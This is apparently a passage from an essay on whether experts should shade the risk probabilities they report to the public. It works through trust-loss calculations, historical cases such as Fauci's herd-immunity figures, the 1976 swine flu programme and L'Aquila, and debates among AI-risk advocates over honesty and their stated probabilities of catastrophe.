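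An authority can also mislead by expressing too much doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its information on vaccines and autism to emphasize uncertainty instead of the scientific consensus. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of this information. Even subtle changes in wording affected how they saw both vaccines and the authorities. The agency's change resembles understating one's confidence, but the experiment did not test how people react when they learn that an expert has deliberately misled them.

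### Whose interests the speaker serves

An audience that discovers a lie learns both that the number was wrong and that the speaker was willing to steer them towards a decision they had not chosen. Colo and Pommey's model explains why audiences may ignore an expert with different aims, and they cite two studies in support of it.

The first is by the political scientist Arthur Lupia (2013). By Colo and Pommey's account, laboratory and survey experiments show that an audience judges a source by whether it seems to share their interests and to have expertise. Once researchers account for those perceptions, knowing whether the speaker shares the audience's party or ideology does not help predict that judgment. If this is right, the expert who says 20% is in a weak position once the misreport is discovered, because the regulator has good reason to doubt that they want the same thing, though no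 reason to doubt the expert's competence. An expert who had honestly overestimated the risk would instead face doubts about competence, and could answer them by correcting the method.

The second study, by Mildenberger and colleagues (2022), gives Colo and Pommey less support than they suggest. They cite it as field evidence that information about climate policy persuades people mainly when they think their interests align with the source's. To study carbon tax rebates, the researchers surveyed Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of a carbon tax and dividend in 2019, and also surveyed a large sample of Swiss residents.

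Telling people the true size of their rebate had a modest effect on support in Switzerland and may have reduced support in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. In both countries, people's perceptions of the rebates depended more on party identity than on an informed view of their own finances. That result fits poorly with the claim that party has no influence beyond perceived interests, although voters may use party as a clue to whose interests a policy serves. The study shows that correct information can fail to persuade, but it did not vary how honest the source was.

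### When lower trust changes behaviour

Lost trust matters to the consequentialist calculation only if it changes what people do. *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation* (2026), a review, finds that people with more trust in institutions consistently report more protective behaviour, such as wearing masks and getting vaccinated. But *Changing beliefs or changing behavior* (2025), another review, concludes that efforts to make health authorities more trustworthy have little or no effect on behaviour, even when they raise trust.

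These findings are compatible. People who trust an agency may also be more cautious, or may live among others who follow its advice, in which case raising trust alone would do little to change behavior. LeClerc's players trusted the aid most at the setting where its advice influenced them least. So a fall in trust after a lie is not enough to predict how many people will ignore the next warning.

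However, the effects of trying to increase trust may be a poor guide to the effects of destroying it. Someone who already follows an agency's advice can't follow it more, but could stop. A regulator who relies on an expert's word to decide whether to impose an expensive measure also depends on trust more directly than a household that can look out of the window for a tornado.

### From tornadoes to a disaster that comes once or never

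In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the average participant's county had received about twelve tornado warnings in five years, so residents could learn from experience how often a tornado followed a warning. A regulator who hears a single warning about a unique disaster cannot learn this way, because one outcome, perhaps decades away, reveals little about whether the stated probability was right.

An exaggerated warning of catastrophe may therefore not cause the gradual loss of response that Trainor and colleagues found. But if trust does fall, the expert has no series of accurate warnings to restore it with. The tornado studies also do not measure how people react when someone discovers the expert's private estimate.

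Experience can also reduce people's response to warnings without reducing their trust. LeClerc reviews research in which people treat a rare event as less likely after repeatedly seeing it fail to happen than after reading the odds. Some people who ignore a tornado warning may trust the forecaster but be used to nothing happening. People cannot get used to repeated false alarms about human extinction in the same way, though they can tire of hearing them.

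These differences matter because a small loss of response would leave the lie worthwhile. Suppose the expert in the running example expects to give ten later warnings at 25%, each worth 65,000 lives if the regulator acts on it. The lie saves 20,000 lives and has a 25% chance of exposure. It does more harm than good only if exposure would lower the chance that the regulator heeds each later warning by more than about 12 percentage points:

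| Fall in the chance of heeding each later warning | Expected lives lost through exposure | Net effect of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6,500 | +13,500 |
| 12.3 points | 20,000 | 0 |
| 30 points | 48,750 | −28,750 |
| 100 points | 162,500 | −142,500 |

The first row uses the four-point drop in the tornado example, from 70% of people acting to 66%. If exposing a lie did no more damage than that, the lie would still save lives on balance, before counting harm to others who relied on the number. Anyone who defends honesty by appealing to lost credibility therefore has to show that people react considerably more strongly to a lie than to an honest false alarm. Lupia's findings make that plausible but do not measure the difference.

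An experiment could measure how learning that a warning was deliberately inflated affects people's response to the next one. An adviser would first warn participants of a 20% chance of disaster, and no disaster would follow. The researchers would then tell some participants, chosen at random, that the adviser had believed the chance was 20%, and tell the others that the adviser had believed it was 10% and inflated it to get them to act. Both groups would receive a new warning of 25% and decide whether to pay for protection. Since both had experienced the same false alarm, any difference between their decisions would come from learning about the lie.

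Even that would leave some doubt about how regulators would respond, because they have more choices than a participant in a game. A regulator who caught the expert inflating a number could refuse to act on the expert's word but still examine the data behind the next warning. That would save some of the lives that would be lost if the regulator stopped trusting the expert completely, and the expert would find it much harder to lie again.

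## Recorded cases of experts who shaded a risk figure

Outside the laboratory, people occasionally learn what an expert or official privately believed when speaking to the public. In the clearest recorded case, the official himself told a newspaper what he had believed.

### Anthony Fauci and herd immunity, 2020

A population reaches *herd immunity* when enough people are immune for a disease to die out. If one infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/*R*. That is 67% when *R* is 3, 80% when it is 5 and 90% when it is 10. An official can have the same motive for shading this threshold as for shading a probability of catastrophe, because people may act differently when they hear a different number.

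Early in the Covid pandemic Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, usually cited the common estimate that herd immunity would require 60% to 70% of people to be immune. In late 2020 he raised the figure to 70% or 75%, and by mid-December to between 75% and 85%. He told Donald McNeil of the New York Times, in an article the Deccan Herald also ran as *How much herd immunity is enough*, that he had done so partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He said he had given 70% to 75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80% or 85%.

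Anthony Fauci told the reporter Donald McNeil that the true herd immunity threshold for Covid-19 might be close to 90%. He had hesitated to raise his public estimate while so many people were wary of vaccines. He still did not want to say 90%, because a target the country might not reach could discourage people. Polls at the time suggested that about 20% of Americans would refuse any vaccine.

In the same interview, Fauci said that nobody knew the real number and that he thought it was between 70% and 90%. His earlier figure of 70% to 75% was at the bottom of that range, so it is hard to call it a plain falsehood. He resembles the speaker who believes only that a probability is between 5% and 20% and chooses to say 20%. But he had let opinion polls influence which part of the range he reported, and listeners would have assumed that the figure reflected only what he knew about the disease.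 The economist David Friedman, in *Fauci, Lying, Greyhound Racing, and Trump*, objects that polls about vaccine acceptance are no evidence about the threshold.

A writer for PLOS defends Fauci by arguing that more contagious variants had raised the threshold. Several epidemiologists told McNeil that the early range was almost certainly too low, so new evidence probably does explain part of the increase, though not Fauci's remark about the polls. A few days after the article appeared, Fauci denied having deliberately distorted his estimates and called his numbers "guestimates", according to Latin Post's *Fauci Denies Deliberately 'Distorting' Herd Immunity Estimates, Settles on 75-80%* (2020).

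He could have declined to give a figure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention offered no estimate and told the public that experts did not know. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the question unanswerable at that point, because nobody knew what numbers to put into the formula.

The lower figures may also have affected people's plans. That December, Fauci said the country could approach herd immunity by the end of the summer if 75% to 80% of Americans took the vaccine (Harvard Gazette, *Fauci says herd immunity possible by fall, ‘normality’ by end of 2021*, 2020). A school or business that planned around that forecast did not know he thought the requirement might be 90%.

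Critics seized on the interview, and the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy ran the headline *And We Should Trust You Now, Dr. Fauci, Because …?* The headline shows how some readers reacted, but not how many people lost trust in him or whether any of them refused a vaccine as a result. No one knows whether the lower figures made people more willing to be vaccinated, either. Willingness rose in the polls during those weeks, but it might have risen just as much if he had said 90% from the start.

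### The swine flu programme, 1976

In January 1976 an unfamiliar influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It killed one, made thirteen others ill and infected perhaps 500 in all. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans. In response, the government planned to vaccinate the whole country. After the plan failed, a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out how his predecessors had made the decision. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) drew on official files and interviews with the people involved, many of whom spoke in confidence.

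They found that the estimates became more alarming as they moved up the government:

| Date in March 1976 | Who was speaking | Chance of a swine flu epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most members of the expert vaccine committee, privately | Between 2% and 20% |
| 13 | David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), in a memo to his superiors | "A strong possibility" |
| 15 | James Dickson, a senior health official, to the health secretary, David Mathews | "Unknown" |
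| 15 | Mathews, in a note to the budget director | There "will" be a major epidemic |
| 22 | Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, to President Ford | No number, though he once offered "one to 99" |
| 24 | Ford, to the public | "A very real possibility" |

The committee members did not tell one another their odds, so nobody had an estimate to pass on. Their estimates also combined two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some members may have had a similar figure in mind for each. The chance of a repeat of 1918 was 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, if both figures were 2%, and 4% if both were 20%. Mathews predicted in his note that the virus would kill a million Americans.

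It is not clear that anyone misreported a probability. Sencer's colleagues thought he was making the strongest case he could. Neustadt and Fineberg are more critical, and believe he saw it as his job to make his superiors do the right thing whatever they thought. In his memo he set out four options, three of them framed for rejection, and insisted on a decision within two weeks. Only the decision to order the vaccine had that deadline, but Sencer tied the decision to inject it to the same date. Neustadt and Fineberg wonder whether Mathews had been persuaded, had not thought it through or wanted to impress the budget director, and suspect some of each.

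Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give numbers. Like many doctors of their generation, they thought it unprofessional to present a personal judgement to laymen as if it were a scientific finding. But their restraint had much the same effect as exaggeration. Dickson recalled that when he answered "unknown", he could tell from Mathews's face what the decision would be.

The private odds are uncertain too. Committee members disclosed them in interviews a year or more later, when they knew that no pandemic had come, and hindsight may have lowered the figures they remembered. Neustadt and Fineberg tried to get three to five accounts of each meeting, but acknowledge that all the accounts relied on participants' imperfect memories.

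Congress provided $135 million, and more than 40 million civilians received the vaccine that autumn. Doctors found only one further case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. In December officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Early data suggested that the vaccine caused about one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would have caused about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

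The CDC's reputation also suffered. A television network's science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that journalists had seen it as almost the last federal agency above suspicion, and that it had "lost its innocence". Califano replaced Sencer with a new CDC director. When the government proposed a much smaller influenza programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from the people responsible for swine flu. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, also concludes that public health lost credibility. But he and Neustadt had thought the effect on the general public was probably small, and said nobody had good information about it.

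Most of this damage came before anybody published the private odds. It is therefore evidence of the harm an oversold false alarm does, but little evidence of how people react when they learn that an expert has hidden an estimate.

Mathews thought an honest estimate of "somewhere between 2% and 20%" would not have changed the decision. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that any probability above zero was enough for action, since no politician could tell voters after an epidemic that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. If he was right, the threshold for acting was so low that stronger language made no difference to the decision.

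A numerical estimate of the risk might still have changed the size of the programme. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet found that if the chance of an epidemic was 10%, and buying and giving the vaccine each cost 50 cents a person, offering it to everyone would not maximise net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59% accepted. Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee, wanted to make the vaccine but wait for another outbreak before using it. A 10% risk can easily justify making 200 million doses without justifying injecting them. Officials who heard only "a strong possibility" had little basis for separating the two decisions.

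Neustadt and Fineberg doubt that a future health secretary could get reluctant doctors to state probabilities. They suggest instead asking the experts what evidence would make them change course, and what course they would then choose. Alexander had asked a similar question at the committee's meeting, and nobody answered it.

### L'Aquila, 2009

In early 2009 a long series of small tremors alarmed people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 30 March Guido Bertolaso, head of the national civil protection department, telephoned a regional official. Blitz Quotidiano's *Plachiamo gli imbecilli la telefonata di Bertolaso prima del terremoto all'Aquila* reports that he said his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, would arrange a meeting there the next day to silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries. Space Daily reports that in the recorded call he described the meeting as a "media event", meant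 to reassure people and "not because we have any fears".

At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that many small earthquakes are not a warning sign of a large one. The volcanologist Franco Barberi said there was no reason to treat a series of weak tremors as a precursor to a strong earthquake. De Bernardinis went further in public. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila il verbale della commissione*, he said the scientific community had confirmed that there was no danger, because the tremors were continually releasing energy. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck, killing 309 people.

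Boschi and Barberi had said that the tremors revealed little about whether a large earthquake was coming. De Bernardinis told people they were safe, which does not follow from that. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026), an economic study of survivors, notes that the public statements contradicted the panel's conclusions and reports that survivors blamed the officials for giving them a false sense of security.

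In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Local people traditionally left their homes after a strong shock. Prosecutors argued that the reassurance had persuaded people to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. In 2014 an appeals court cleared the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's supreme court upheld both decisions in November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

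Many scientists abroad thought Italy was punishing its experts for failing to predict an earthquake. Shore (2012), in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*, replies that the prosecutor began by accepting that nobody could have predicted it. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the appeal verdict seemed appropriate, because it separated the scientists' analysis from the official's public statements.

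None of this establishes that anyone lied. A manslaughter conviction does not require a lie, and no document records what probability De Bernardinis privately gave to a major earthquake. He may have misunderstood the scientists and believed that small tremors made a large one less likely. The telephone call shows that Bertolaso wanted to reassure people before the experts had met. But if he meant what he said about having no fears, the call is also evidence that he believed the reassurance. Official hazard maps rated the area's risk as moderate, which would have made that easier to believe.

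An honest statement might have sounded almost as calm. The scientists could have said that a major earthquake was unlikely in any given week, that they could not predict one from the tremors, and that old buildings would be dangerous if it came. People could then have decided for themselves how much risk to accept. A probability far too low to justify evacuating a city may still be high enough for a family to spend a night in the car after a strong shock. Some people would have stayed in bed anyway, so nobody can say how many of the 309 who died would have lived.

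### Kelsey Piper and the early warnings about Covid

The journalist Kelsey Piper was reporting for Vox when Covid began to spread. In private, she was taking the threat of a serious pandemic more seriously than her readers could tell from her articles. She later wrote on Twitter that she deeply regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family.

As far as anyone has shown, she published nothing she believed to be false, so she withheld her view rather than misreporting it. Still, readers who relied on her to judge how worried to be would have got the wrong impression. A journalist in that position may reasonably think that a private hunch does not meet the standard for print, or that contradicting public health agencies without firm evidence would be irresponsible. But she could have given the official view and then added, as her own uncertain judgement, that she was more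 worried than that and was making preparations.

The gap between her articles and her conversations at home became public only because she disclosed it. Readers had no way to compare the two, and no later event would have revealed the difference.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, describes a similar regret about a balanced answer he gave on Covid early in 2020. He wishes he had sent a message in capital letters telling people to cancel their travel, stock up on food and get their parents somewhere safe. But while Kelsey Piper regretted keeping back what she believed at the time, Aaronson's message is what he would have written had he known how things would turn out. He says it would have fared better "in the judgment of history", but given what he believed then, sending it would have been exaggerating. Regret after a disaster can make exaggeration look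 like candour, because the people who were most alarmed turned out to be right, whatever their reasons.

### The misreports that nobody discovers

Two people disclosed the gap between what they believed and what they had said publicly, confidential interviews revealed the swine flu odds, and a lawyer in L'Aquila obtained the recording of Bertolaso's call. Nobody uncovered any of these gaps by comparing a forecast with what happened. These sources show that people who speak about risk sometimes tell the public less than they believe, or something different. They cannot show how often this happens, because there is no count of the cases that stayed secret.

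Those missing cases are unlikely to resemble the known ones. Suppose ten officials each believe there is a 10% chance of a separate disaster, and each tells the public 2% to prevent panic. On average one disaster happens, and investigators go through the calls and emails of the official who gave that estimate, but not those of the other nine. If no earthquake had struck L'Aquila that April, few people outside the city would have heard of Bertolaso's call. Similarly, Califano commissioned the swine flu study to learn from a programme that had gone wrong.

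Recorded cases can make misreporting look more harmful than it is, because investigators may uncover harmful misreports more often than helpful ones. Suppose there are 100 false numbers, of which 60 do more good than harm and 40 do more harm than good. If investigators uncover half of the harmful ones but only one in twenty of the helpful ones, the record will contain 20 harmful cases and 3 helpful ones. About 87% of the known misreports will then have done more harm than good, although the true share is 40%. An act consequentialist can therefore fairly object when someone cites a list of scandals as evidence that such lies nearly always backfire.

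The objection is not evidence in favour of lying, however, because some harm from lying is hidden too. If a foundation funds the wrong programme after hearing an inflated estimate of 20%, the people it would otherwise have saved will never know why they went without help. An official's false reassurance may cause no deaths this time but still teach a city's residents to ignore tremors. Successful lies and lies whose harm went unnoticed are both missing from the record, and nobody knows which are more common.

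Confessions are also selective because the worst offenders have the most reason to keep quiet. People who volunteer that they shaded a figure or withheld a warning probably care more about honesty than those who say nothing, and may have been less dishonest.

Historians could get a fairer sample from records that become public on a fixed date, whether or not a disaster followed. An agency might collect its advisers' private probability estimates before each public warning, seal them, and publish them all ten years later. Researchers could then compare the private and public figures both for disasters that happened and for those that didn't. Advisers who knew about the arrangement would have a reason to keep the two figures the same, which might prevent some misreporting but would make the archive less useful for studying it.

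## What advocates on AI risk say they do

People who warn about AI have argued openly about one another's honesty, and a few have described their own habits, though there is no archive of their private estimates. Much of what they say is about understating the danger.

### The accusation of 2023

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made the most direct accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had been asking researchers, investors and politicians about pausing work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They reported that too many of these people wanted progress to stop but publicly argued for something milder so that others would keep taking them seriously. These people avoided outright falsehoods, but Leahy and Alfour still call it lying because they count hiding a belief as a lie if it predictably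 misleads people, whatever the motive.

Leahy and Alfour wrote that there was "more than a 10% chance we all die" if AGI progress did not stop, and that many people in AI safety believed this but had not said so publicly. Their main example of this silence involved responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause as its models become more capable. People who privately wanted a halt praised these policies loudly, and Leahy and Alfour kept hearing that hardly anyone else wanted a halt.

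Some advocates on AI risk argue that people should be honest even if honesty seems to raise the chance of catastrophe. They present this as a choice between fixed duties and consequentialism, but most of their reasons are about consequences. They say that lies mislead possible allies, make lying more acceptable to people nearby, and stop those who agree from finding one another. This is largely the argument that lying damages the epistemic commons, the shared information people rely on.

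Their evidence is mostly private conversation, which outsiders cannot check, but they name the AI researcher Paul Christiano and call his silence the loudest. Christiano, who proposed acting as if everyone would know your choice, replied in 2023 that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the world would be safer if it built AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That is starker than his earlier reply, but the word "now" suggests that his beliefs had changed as well as his language.

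### Whether the accused believed it

Other critics of the post doubted that the people accused in it held the belief in question. One thought that if a regulator required well-made scaling policies, they could bring the risk below 5%, partly by halting development where necessary. Another complained that the 10% figure was unclear, because it could mean the risk if companies did not stop that day or the risk if they never stopped under any circumstances.

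One person can sincerely give several numbers for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 30% if nobody ever restrains AI development and 5% if governments enforce good rules, and thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will. Their overall credence is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. They could honestly say 5%, 10% or 30%, depending on the question. A listener who heard 30% at a rally and 5% at a company meeting, without the conditions, might wrongly conclude that the speaker was misreporting.

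### Leaving something out and answering falsely

Many replies objected to the word "lie". One critic pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour is not being dishonest if they campaign for $15 because it might pass. Another said that he takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it. People who meet him presumably assume that he doesn't take them, but he has not lied to them. Whether silence misleads in a way that matters depends on what listeners could reasonably expect the speaker to tell them.

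A third commenter had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. The commenter thought many of them argued for regulation by citing the risk that AI would help someone make a biological weapon, although they worried more about AI itself taking over. They believed the weapons risk was real and found it easier to defend. The commenter did not consider this lying, but thought it would be a lie if they were asked directly about a takeover and implied a lower risk than they believed. The commenter guessed that many would do this, but admitted to having "no specific evidence".

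Only the direct answer would be a misreport. Stressing biological weapons is closer to a palter, a true statement meant to mislead.

The same commenter described why policy staff fear blunt newcomers. Some enthusiastic young people get meetings with congressional staff, reveal that they don't understand how Congress works, and propose a licensing scheme for AI. The congressional staff are polite but laugh about it later. Six months afterwards, an established group proposes something similar and finds the staff already associate the idea with fools. The commenter thought this really happened, but that fear of it led policy staff to press one another to keep quiet about their strongest views.

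Even if the fear is justified, it is a reason to prepare better or stay silent, not to give a false number. The evidence for it is also thin. Some of it comes from *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a published conversation between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. OliviaJ had heard second-hand that a congressional office took one person less seriously after they mentioned extinction. Other staffers had told her that the subject would be poorly received, without giving examples.

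Her account of her own behaviour is better evidence. She was often tempted to mention extinction only briefly, then turn to whatever true point was closest to her policy proposal. She also worried that advisers who talk in an even tone about AI's immense potential and immense risks don't sound as if they think everyone might die, and she doubted that officials who heard them took a 10% chance of doom seriously. A speaker who gives an accurate number can therefore still leave a false impression by sounding unconcerned.

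OliviaJ also reported something closer to a planned lie. A few people in AI governance had told her that they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked how they knew each other, and they wanted her to do the same. They were hiding their links to effective altruism, which had lost much of its reputation when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. This shows that some people in the field were prepared to mislead someone who asked a direct question, though the question was about a friendship rather than a probability.

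### Jason Matheny's "I don't know"

Habryka thought that Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, gave a misleading answer to a direct question about risk at a Senate hearing in 2023. Senator Gary Peters had asked him what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Matheny answered, "I don't know", and called it a very difficult question. He then listed measures he thought worth taking whether AGI was near or far off, such as outside testing and tracking where large amounts of computing power go.

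Habryka argued that this answer concealed what Matheny believed, and though unsure whether to call it a lie, said "it sure doesn't feel honest". Another commenter thought calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch, and added that people in the field had generally been open about catastrophic risk. For example, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public statement on extinction.

To show that Matheny misreported, someone would need a record of him expressing a more definite view around the same time. Habryka offered only his own impression of Matheny's beliefs. "I don't know" may be an honest answer from someone whose estimate runs from 1% to 40%, though giving that range would have told the senator much more.

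In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI writes that he doesn't know his probability of literal extinction. But he also calls the pace of AI development "frankly terrifying" and says humanity will need luck to avoid all the ways it could go badly.

### Accusers and their own conduct

Habryka and OliviaJ agreed with much of what Leahy and Alfour had written, but both distrusted Conjecture. OliviaJ said Conjecture often left out information knowing that this would mislead people. Habryka said Alfour had pressed him to remove comments critical of OpenAI from LessWrong, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy with OpenAI harder. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account of this from Conjecture.

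If Habryka's account is right, Alfour once followed the kind of reasoning he condemns in others. His accusation could still be true, and the episode may show how tempting the reasoning is. But it is also a reason to treat each side's description of the other with care, because these people competed for influence and several had quarrelled before.

Their accusations would be easier to test if more of the conversations had been public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, discussion of AI safety has largely taken place in private, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they can reach. In private, someone can tell a minister one thing and a colleague another with little risk that anybody will compare the two.

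### True reasons that were not the speaker's own

The policy writer Dean Ball said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he entered AI policy largely to defend open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He feared that a few companies would otherwise become far too powerful. In public, however, he tended to argue that open models help innovation and spread the technology. He believed those arguments too, but chose them to suit what he called the "locally optimal discursive environment".

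Ball did not misreport a probability and seems to have said nothing he thought false. But readers would have misjudged how much his case depended on a prediction about concentrated power, so they would not have known to question that prediction.

He also said he would bet in financial markets on his expectations about AI but would not base policy recommendations on them, because he distrusts his own intuitions and policies affect many people. This is a reasonable way to separate an estimate from a decision. It misleads only if the audience infers from his cautious recommendations that he expects an uneventful future, and he could prevent that by telling them what he expects.

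### Whether candour costs influence

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, disputes the assumption behind tactical silence, that speaking plainly reduces a person's influence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much greater worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

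The guests had understated their fears to someone who was already more alarmed than they dared to sound. But this is only one dinner, and the author who chose it as an example wants people to speak up and says he cannot share all the details.

His other evidence is the praise his book received. He approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. He also reports that few of the famous people he emailed without an introduction replied, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would yet do so in public. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly endorse a stark warning, but not that such a warning gets laws passed.

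Soares and a friend drew different lessons from the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend had helped draft the bill, and Soares had advised making it much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that a still milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary red tape, because nobody who expected human extinction would respond by asking for an annual report. He concedes that the outcome fits both explanations.

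Soares calls it cowardly to say that AI companies put civilisation at risk in "unlikely but extreme cases" if the speaker thinks the danger is substantial. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 10% can truthfully call it unlikely, so their fault is only in the emphasis. Someone who puts it at 60% would be misreporting the probability, even without giving a number.

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) describes how experts warned his colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI that they could not talk to politicians about extinction. In just over a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers about the risk of extinction, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour takes this as proof that the experts were wrong and that fear of seeming extreme had set the field back ten years.

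A commenter counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112, and looked up five of them. One had given a speech on superintelligence, while the others seemed to have said nothing about AI or to have talked about other problems with it. The head of a French group that does similar work was more impressed. ControlAI's record is good evidence that some politicians keep listening when they hear about extinction. Showing that mentioning it works better than a cautious approach would require trying both on similar lawmakers.

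The general public may react differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings of extinction increased. The survey cannot show that the warnings caused the fall. The essay accepts that the risk is serious and praises ControlAI's work with politicians, but argues that campaigners should start with something else when addressing the public. Advocates can follow this advice without hiding anything, as long as they give their real estimate when asked.

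### The numbers people state in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

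Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In 2023, Leahy and Alfour had asked people in his position to say something close to this. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These responses confirm that people inside the company are afraid, but not that they had all been hiding it, since Amodei had given an alarming number in public years earlier.

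Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gathers most of the figures below. Hubinger's comes from his own post.

| Person | Stated probability of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade, for the death of all humans |
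| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No figure, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Two people in the table could therefore agree on how likely each outcome is and still state different numbers.

Hinton has come closest to admitting that he understated his figure. In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but did not give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. He instead offered 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that took account of the opinions of everybody he knew.

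Hinton's words fit two readings. He may have reached 50% on his own, then sincerely lowered his estimate to 10% to 20% because well-informed people disagreed, or he may have still believed 50% and stated a lower number to stay close to his colleagues' estimates. Even on the second reading, he gave deference as his reason and did not mention wanting to change what his audience did, so this was not clearly misreporting.

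The choice of number could still matter a great deal, because the regulator in the running example would do nothing after hearing 15% but adopt the measure after hearing 50%. In 2024 Hinton disclosed both figures, as an honest outlier should. Someone who heard only "10% to 20%" from him in 2026 would not know he had also given another figure.

A staff member at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy similarly distinguished between their own reasoning and the view they reached after considering other people's opinions. Since 2010, they had reasoned that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but they were less sure once they gave weight to what others thought. Yudkowsky suspects that people make such moderate statements largely because of what they can say in polite company. The staff member attributes the statements mainly to different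 views about how confident anyone can be. Outsiders cannot tell from the wording who is right, because it would be the same either way.

### The charge of overstating

People who accuse AI researchers of overstating the danger mostly criticize the basis for the researchers' numbers rather than the researchers' sincerity. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when the question is too complicated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public will take a number from someone with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

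These are good reasons to give the number little weight, but they are not evidence that Hubinger's real estimate is lower. Even Yampolskiy's 99.99% is at worst an honest error if he believes it. A speaker can still mislead people about where a number came from. Hinton avoids this by telling audiences that anyone who gives such estimates is making "a wild guess" from gut feeling.

Retelling can also distort a number. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's figure as covering the next decade, but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. That makes the estimate much more alarming, and a reader who saw only the second version might accuse Hubinger of exaggerating.

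Many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". A company could profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold, so evidence of a profit motive would not establish what they believe.

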